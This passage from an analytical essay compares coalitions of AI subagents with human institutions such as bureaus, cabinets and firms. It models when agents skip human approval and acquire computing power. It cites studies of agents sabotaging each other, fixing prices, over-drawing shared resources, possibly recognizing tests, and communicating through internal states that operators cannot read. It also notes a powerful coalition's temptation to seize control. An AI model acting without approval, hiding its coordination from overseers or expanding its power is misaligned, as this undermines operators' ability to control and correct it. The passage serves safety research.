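If the other system is off, waiting is best, so each system is corrigible by itself. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if each expects the other to act, both act and each gets only 3. A system that knows its rival won't shut down should act only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to act. The bad outcome therefore requires each system to strongly suspect the other, and communication might reduce that suspicion.

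The problem can also arise between agents that serve the same people. In this version, the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is sure enough of its plan prefers not to ask. Let $\mu$ be the value the agent expects from its plan, $\sigma$ its uncertainty about that value, and $\beta$ a measure of how error-prone it thinks the human is. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution, a single agent waits when

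$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

When $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, an agent waits for approval as long as $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Two agents that each expect 0.4 from their own plan would both wait if they were alone. But if carrying out both plans adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects the other to act expects 0.55 from its own plan, so it acts too. Both agents acting without approval is therefore a stable outcome.

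Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the value of both plans together is the sum of their separate values, however many agents there are. They stress that even a small departure from this condition removes the guarantee. But a small departure affects only agents that were already close to acting. With a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.2 from its own plan would still wait.

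Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had found that designers can make agents corrigible in particular games by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and about how rational the human is. This is compatible with Agrawal and colleagues' result that corrigibility need not survive. Agrawal and colleagues' main analysis also leaves out conversation, repeated dealings and chains of command, any of which could make a real team easier or harder to correct.

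### Power under a veto or a bargain

None of these experiments directly measured how much power a team acquires under a veto or bargaining rule. Most used copies of one model, and Shen and colleagues' teams also shared a goal. The agents that fixed prices took money from outsiders, but each set its own price and none could block another. The agents that rewrote a program in different languages negotiated, but over software they already controlled.

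In a direct test, researchers could give three agents different uses for computing time and let them decide whether to acquire more from outsiders. The researchers could run the test under majority rule, then with a veto for each agent, and then with side payments. If the agents and their goals stayed the same, any consistent difference in how much they acquired would come from the rule. The researchers could also give some teams extra computing time at the start, which a team would keep unless all three agents agreed to return it, to see whether vetoes preserve power as well as prevent its growth.

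## How would a coalition of AI subagents differ from a human institution?

The three agents in such a test would be separate programs. Some researchers also expect coalitions to form inside a single model, where it is much less clear what the members are or whether the model has distinct members.

### One model or several

*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that two AI outputs can belong together in several ways. They may come from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), from the same conversation, from agents that share a set of notes, or from training that rewarded them jointly.

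Shared rewards are probably a better predictor than shared weights of whether a coalition's members will act as one. If one model plays red, blue and green in a board game, and training rewards each player's moves only when that player does well, red has no direct reason to help green even though they share a network. The copies of Claude that sabotaged each other's software also had identical weights. Conversely, Claude and GPT could take turns in a conversation while training rewards them as one player.

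*The Pando Problem* takes its name from an aspen grove in Utah that looks like thousands of trees but grows from one root system. It warns that much thinking about AI safety assumes, as we do with humans, that we can easily tell which individual is acting.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit suggests that an AI system may consist of smaller systems that track different goals, such as helping the user and avoiding harm. He wants a mathematical theory that treats a whole and its parts as the same kind of thing, since companies and their departments are both agents. He counts something as an agent if we can predict it better by attributing goals and beliefs to it.

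Critics reply that even a human mind is poorly described as a group of agents, and that this description appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. They expect advanced AI systems to have separate components, such as a memory and a planner, but no component with its own goal. If they are right, the research on coalitions doesn't apply to a single model.

Kulveit still expects early human-level AI to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. He adds that a whole need not be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but much less than its members. Ngo, who also treats goals as subagents, accepts that they share many facts and memories, and thinks the important subagents are nearly as complex as a whole person. But the more two subagents share, the harder it is to distinguish them from one undecided agent.

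There is some evidence of debate inside models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined how models worked through 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to write out its reasoning before answering, was about 21 percentage points more likely to switch between perspectives than a related model without that training, after controlling for text length. In another experiment, smaller models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective when training rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers.

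These perspectives disagree about how to solve a problem, though, and training rewards them all for the same answer. It isn't clear that they have goals of their own. The findings about human institutions are therefore safer to apply to teams of agents with different instructions or rewards.

### Members without salaries or careers

Niskanen's theory requires officials who gain personally from a larger budget. AI subagents have no salary, promotion or seat on another company's board to gain, so many explanations of why bureaus and firms grow apply less well to them.

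But much of the evidence against those explanations also depends on private rewards. Some officials prefer slack or interesting work to a bigger budget, and many managers seem to prefer a quiet life. A subagent may have neither preference. It would then resemble one of Downs's zealots, who put all their slack into the bureau's work. An AI bureau could therefore fit Niskanen's original model better than human bureaus do.

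Training may also supply something like a salary. Suppose a subagent earns one point for every problem it solves, and it solves five problems with its usual computing time and eight with twice as much. If the extra time carries no penalty, training will reinforce the habit of asking for it. If training deducts four points for the extra time, the subagent gains three points but loses four by asking, and the habit should fade.

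Agents can compete for resources even when they have no career to advance. In simulations from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents needed a limited supply of cheap computing power and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Some repeatedly took the cheap supply and left others with slower or unaffordable service. Across the paper's experiments, instructions to behave fairly often did not prevent such behaviour unless the system enforced them. But the agents were competing over a fixed supply, so this is better evidence about internal than external power.

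### Who can leave and who can be replaced

A human coalition has to keep its members from leaving, and growth can supply the spare resources that keep them satisfied. A subagent usually depends on its operator's computers and can't take a job elsewhere. A coalition of subagents should therefore need less growth to hold together, unless a member can stop cooperating and controls something the others need.

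A subagent's veto is much weaker than a human coalition partner's because the operator, or another agent with enough access, may be able to replace a member that objects. A software team might swap that member for a more agreeable copy, while a prime minister can't replace a coalition partner with a more agreeable one that holds the same number of seats. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, agents stopped emailing colleagues who refused to help.

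Replacing a subagent inside one model could be harder. Lee and colleagues mathematically analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a benevolent character in a language model also brings out a hostile counterpart. In their framework, drawing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more than only strengthening the benevolent one. Changing one member may therefore change the others, which is less of a problem when the members are separate programs.

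### Copies that make the same mistakes

Penrose argued that the supply of experienced managers limits a firm's growth. With AI agents, this limit may largely disappear, because a company can copy an agent that already knows its business. *AGIs as collectives* predicts strong incentives to copy a trained AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can) many times and let the copies share what they learn.

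Subagents that are copies of each other make it easier for a coalition to expand its power but add little restraint. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a second veto player with the same preferences as the first blocks nothing new. In the example of five agents that each refuse a fifth of the time, giving each agent a veto raised the team's refusal rate to 67% only because the agents refused independently. If all five refuse in the same cases, the rate stays at 20%.

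Using models from different companies only partly prevents subagents from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them.

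Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models gave the right answer 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Part of this gap may reflect the weaker models in the vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, some model usually had the right answer. Giving every model a veto would have let that model block the majority's wrong answer, but it would also have let mistaken models block correct answers.

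These studies measure factual errors, and two models can make the same mistakes while pursuing different goals. But if similar training also produces similar goals, a committee of AI models will have fewer independent vetoes than members. Vetoes would then restrain AI systems less than the evidence from human governments suggests.

Shared goals would also weaken Olson's prediction about free-riding. If five copies want the same result and each cares as much about the others' burdens as its own, none benefits by leaving the work to another. This removes an obstacle to joint expansion, but it also means no member is tempted to start a conflict that benefits itself and harms the others.

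Copying can distort the decision rule too. If every copy gets a vote, a subagent could win a majority by copying itself. The rule Lee and colleagues use avoids this if two copies must split the original's weight, because the group's choice then stays the same.

### Agreements that members can check

Political parties can rarely enforce the kinds of contracts that would turn Wentworth and Lorell's committee into a single agent, but software could automatically enforce some of them among AI subagents. For example, if members agree to limit the size of their projects, a payment system could refuse to fund anything larger, so nobody would be tempted to break the deal. Automatic enforcement therefore weakens the prediction that members will overspend from a shared budget.

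The prediction still seems to hold when nobody builds such a system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared fisheries and pastures. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have preserved it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents took too much from a shared electricity reserve that recovered only under moderate use, even though each needed it later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points to monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, much as Ostrom did for human communities.

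An agreement about goals is harder to enforce. Two AI systems could build a successor together, each checking the successor's code before handing over its own resources. This would work best if the code stated the successor's goals explicitly, but in a neural network, goals may be spread across billions of weights that neither side can interpret. An agent could also change its goals before the inspection. If it threatens to be furious unless it gets the larger share, it might rewrite itself to make the threat true and then honestly prove it.

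Better enforcement helps the parties to an agreement but may hurt outsiders, so it could make expansion either more or less likely. In the example of the army, the navy and the steelmakers, an enforceable contract would let the navy and the steelmakers pay the army to give up its province, and the coalition could avoid expansion that harmed its own members. But the three could also use a contract to hold together an alliance against the seven groups that had to pay.

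Inspection could also help whoever funds the system. An operator can give the same AI agent many different budgets and compare the results, which a legislature can't do with last year's road programme. This weakens Niskanen's assumption that only the bureau knows its costs, provided the agent doesn't recognize the test and behave differently.

### If members can communicate easily

*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that large collectives can share only simple aims. This conjecture depends on how people coordinate when they can't discuss everything. They look for a choice that each expects the others to make, which game theorists call a Schelling point. For a large organization, the safest such choice is to keep the organization going in roughly its current form, and power usually helps with that.

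Smaller organizations should be able to keep richer aims. The *Notes* cite Kongō Gumi, a Japanese construction firm that has existed for almost 1,500 years and was a fairly small family business for most of that time. The example is odd because a firm that lasts so long may prioritize survival more than most. The *Notes* also mention AI companies that began with a focus on safety and turned to making AI more capable, but competition could explain that shift just as well as poor communication.

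Poor communication can't be the only reason composite agents grow, because small groups whose members can talk freely also expand. A coalition cabinet, for example, has only a few party leaders, yet its partners may still overspend because they want different things.

AI agents may be able to share far more information than people can. They usually exchange text, which one model has to write and another has to read. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) instead translates one model's internal state into a form that another can use. In early tests with agents that had different information, this was 8.5 times faster than text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested a similar method on pairs of Qwen3 models in which the receiver hadn't seen the sender's material. The method did better than text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and models. But models with different designs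 can't use each other's internal states directly, so someone has to build a translator (*Beyond tokens*, 2026).

If the conjecture is right, easier communication gives a coalition less reason to fall back on survival and power as shared goals. Its members could agree on a more specific goal, such as treating a disease without acquiring more computers than the work needs. They could also use easier communication to plan a larger expansion.

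Easier communication may also remove a limit on a coalition's size. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that human companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. If all the workers were AI systems that faithfully served the chief executive, most of the costs that come from conflicting values would disappear. The argument is weaker for subagents with different goals, which could exchange messages instantly and still spend a long time bargaining.

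In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't collect the local knowledge that good decisions depend on, such as a shopkeeper's knowledge of regular customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to record much of this knowledge and pass it on, which would make central control more efficient. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

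In their model, central control is certain to be better if coordination raises the value of a local manager's work enough. If the manager can achieve 20% of that work's uncoordinated value alone, an increase of more than 60% is enough. This strengthens the case for larger firms but weakens the advantage local bureaus get from knowing more than their sponsors.

Fast communication is also harder to inspect. People can read text messages between agents, but they can't simply read the internal states that agents transfer to each other. Members might reach agreements more easily while their operator struggles to see what they agreed.

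### Merging instead of bargaining

AI agents might avoid some bargaining by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to negotiate, enforce contracts and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these difficulties but have more trouble making managers serve the owners. Two AI systems might avoid the trouble with managers by creating a third system to pursue a combination of their goals.

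A complete merger would remove the internal conflicts behind vetoes, free-riding and overspending. Tarsney's results for a single agent would then apply without adjustment.

The members would still have to agree on how to combine their goals. Suppose two subagents value every processor equally, and the merged agent gives one a weight of 51% and the other 49%. If it maximizes the weighted total, it gives every processor to the subagent with the 51% weight. The two could use a lottery instead, but the loser would want to back out.

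Ngo observes that bodies with simple, legible goals merge more easily. Companies can combine through acquisitions partly because they share a fairly clear aim, making money for shareholders. Royal marriages could help unite Spain because the rulers' interests stood in for their countries'. If a small council controlled advanced AI, a dictatorship might join in return for a seat for its dictator, while a democracy might be divided over whether its current leader should have so much power.

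This creates a second way for aims to become simple. Even if subagents can communicate complicated values, those that simplify their goals may find it easier to join a powerful coalition, and others might then have to simplify theirs to keep up. Ngo replies that few existing agents want this to happen to them, so they have good reason to cooperate against it. But members who share a budget often fail to cooperate even though they also have good reason to.

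### What training selects

Surviving firms can look as if they want to grow, even when luck explains their size. AI developers, by contrast, select models on purpose by reinforcing behaviour that scores well in training. They can also keep the versions they reject, so it is easier to tell what selection favoured among models than among firms, when the failed firms closed long ago.

How a coalition of subagents behaves depends on whether training selects its members together or separately. Cells in a body live or die together, so evolution has favoured cells that cooperate. The people in a village also depend on each other, but one family can prosper while another starves. Subagents rewarded only for the team's result should behave more like cells. The human findings about rivalry and shared budgets are more relevant if training rewards each subagent for its own result.

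When a team shares a reward, a member that contributed nothing still gets credit for the team's success. This slows learning and could let free-riding persist.

Competition also continues after training, as companies copy the models that customers prefer and retire others. If customers prefer systems that finish large jobs without asking for permission, this selection could favour expansion even if training did not.

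### Sponsors, rivals and law

Of Niskanen's three conditions, evidence from human institutions best supports the weak sponsor. An AI system's sponsor is its operator, who can cap its computing power or shut it down far more quickly than a legislature can close a bureau. But an operator who approves every request automatically has less control than a legislature that bargains. Caps and shutdowns also work only while the system depends on computers the operator controls.

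A coalition may have several sponsors with different interests. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood give the example of two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a seafront road. Control fails if a car takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the view. Cooperation fails if both cars take the same road and cause congestion, even though each is following its passenger's wishes. Making every subagent obey its own sponsor therefore doesn't ensure that the coalition serves all the sponsors.

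Rivals restrain most human institutions by making power risky to pursue. An AI coalition would face similar risks if its rivals were equally capable, but fewer if it were far ahead of everyone else. Tarsney's argument suggests that such a lead would make the coalition more tempted to seize control.

Law may restrain AI coalitions less than it restrains firms. Courts can fine a company because it has a legal identity that persists when its employees change. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it hard to establish which one caused harm. But AI systems generally can't own property in their own name. They need a person or company to rent computers for them, and courts can hold that renter responsible.

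### Three subagents and one computing bill

Suppose an AI system has three subagents. One designs drugs, one forecasts sales and one writes software. The system can rent computing power from an outside company at 6 points per unit, and each subagent pays a third of the bill. The first unit each subagent uses is worth 11 points to it, and the next five are worth 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1.

A subagent that had to pay the full price would use three units, because the fourth is worth only 5. The decision rule changes this:

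| Decision rule | Units rented if all three can use them | Units rented if one has no use for them |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8 | 8 |
| Unanimity, without side payments | 9 | 0 |
| Unanimity, with side payments | 9 | 6 |
| Each spends from the shared budget | 15 | 10 |
| Complete merger | 9 | 6 |

Under majority rule, Riker's theory predicts that two subagents will rent computing power for themselves and make the third help pay. Together they pay only 4 of the 6 points for each unit, so they take four units each. Both gain 16 and the third loses 16. This prediction fails if training rewarded all three for the same result, because the two would then share the third's loss. It could also fail if the subagents don't know who will be left out. Each would then prefer a rule that gives every subagent three units and a certain gain of 9, because the average gain under majority rule is only 5.3.

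Under unanimity, Tsebelis's theory predicts growth only if every subagent prefers a larger system to the current one. If all three subagents can use the computing power, they can rent three units each and gain 9 each. The table assumes that they divide the gains equally. The coalition then rents more than it would under majority rule, even though every member has a veto. If the software subagent needs no extra computing power, it refuses to pay for the others, and the system rents nothing.

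The software subagent may drop that refusal if the others can compensate it. With three units each, the drug and sales subagents gain 15 each and the software subagent loses 12, so the other two can cover its loss and still have 18 left to divide. But the software subagent might demand nearly all of the 18, and the deal could fail if the others refuse. The prediction also fails if the operator or the other subagents can replace the one that objects.

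A small test of AI committees suggests that vetoes block proposals. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six AI evaluators judge six technical designs under several decision rules. The group tended to accept fewer designs under rules that gave more protection to individual objections. Under one compromise rule, it accepted two designs, then three after a single revision. The test covered only six designs in one run, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement, and the evaluators weren't deciding whether to acquire anything.

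Weingast and colleagues' theory predicts the most growth when subagents share a budget. Each subagent pays only 2 points for every unit it uses because the others share the cost, so it takes five units. The system then rents 15 units, and each subagent gains 5 points, compared with 9 if they had all stopped at three units. The prediction fails if software enforces a limit or if the subagents count one another's costs as their own.

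A merger would reduce the 15 units to 9, but it would raise the 8 units under majority rule to 9, and the zero under a veto to 6. Unifying the system can therefore make it seek more computing power or less. The table also assumes that the merged agent allocates its computing power well. In *R³-Bench* (2026), a single model had to solve six problems with one shared budget. When the budget was very tight, the model missed solvable problems most often because it had used the whole budget on others.
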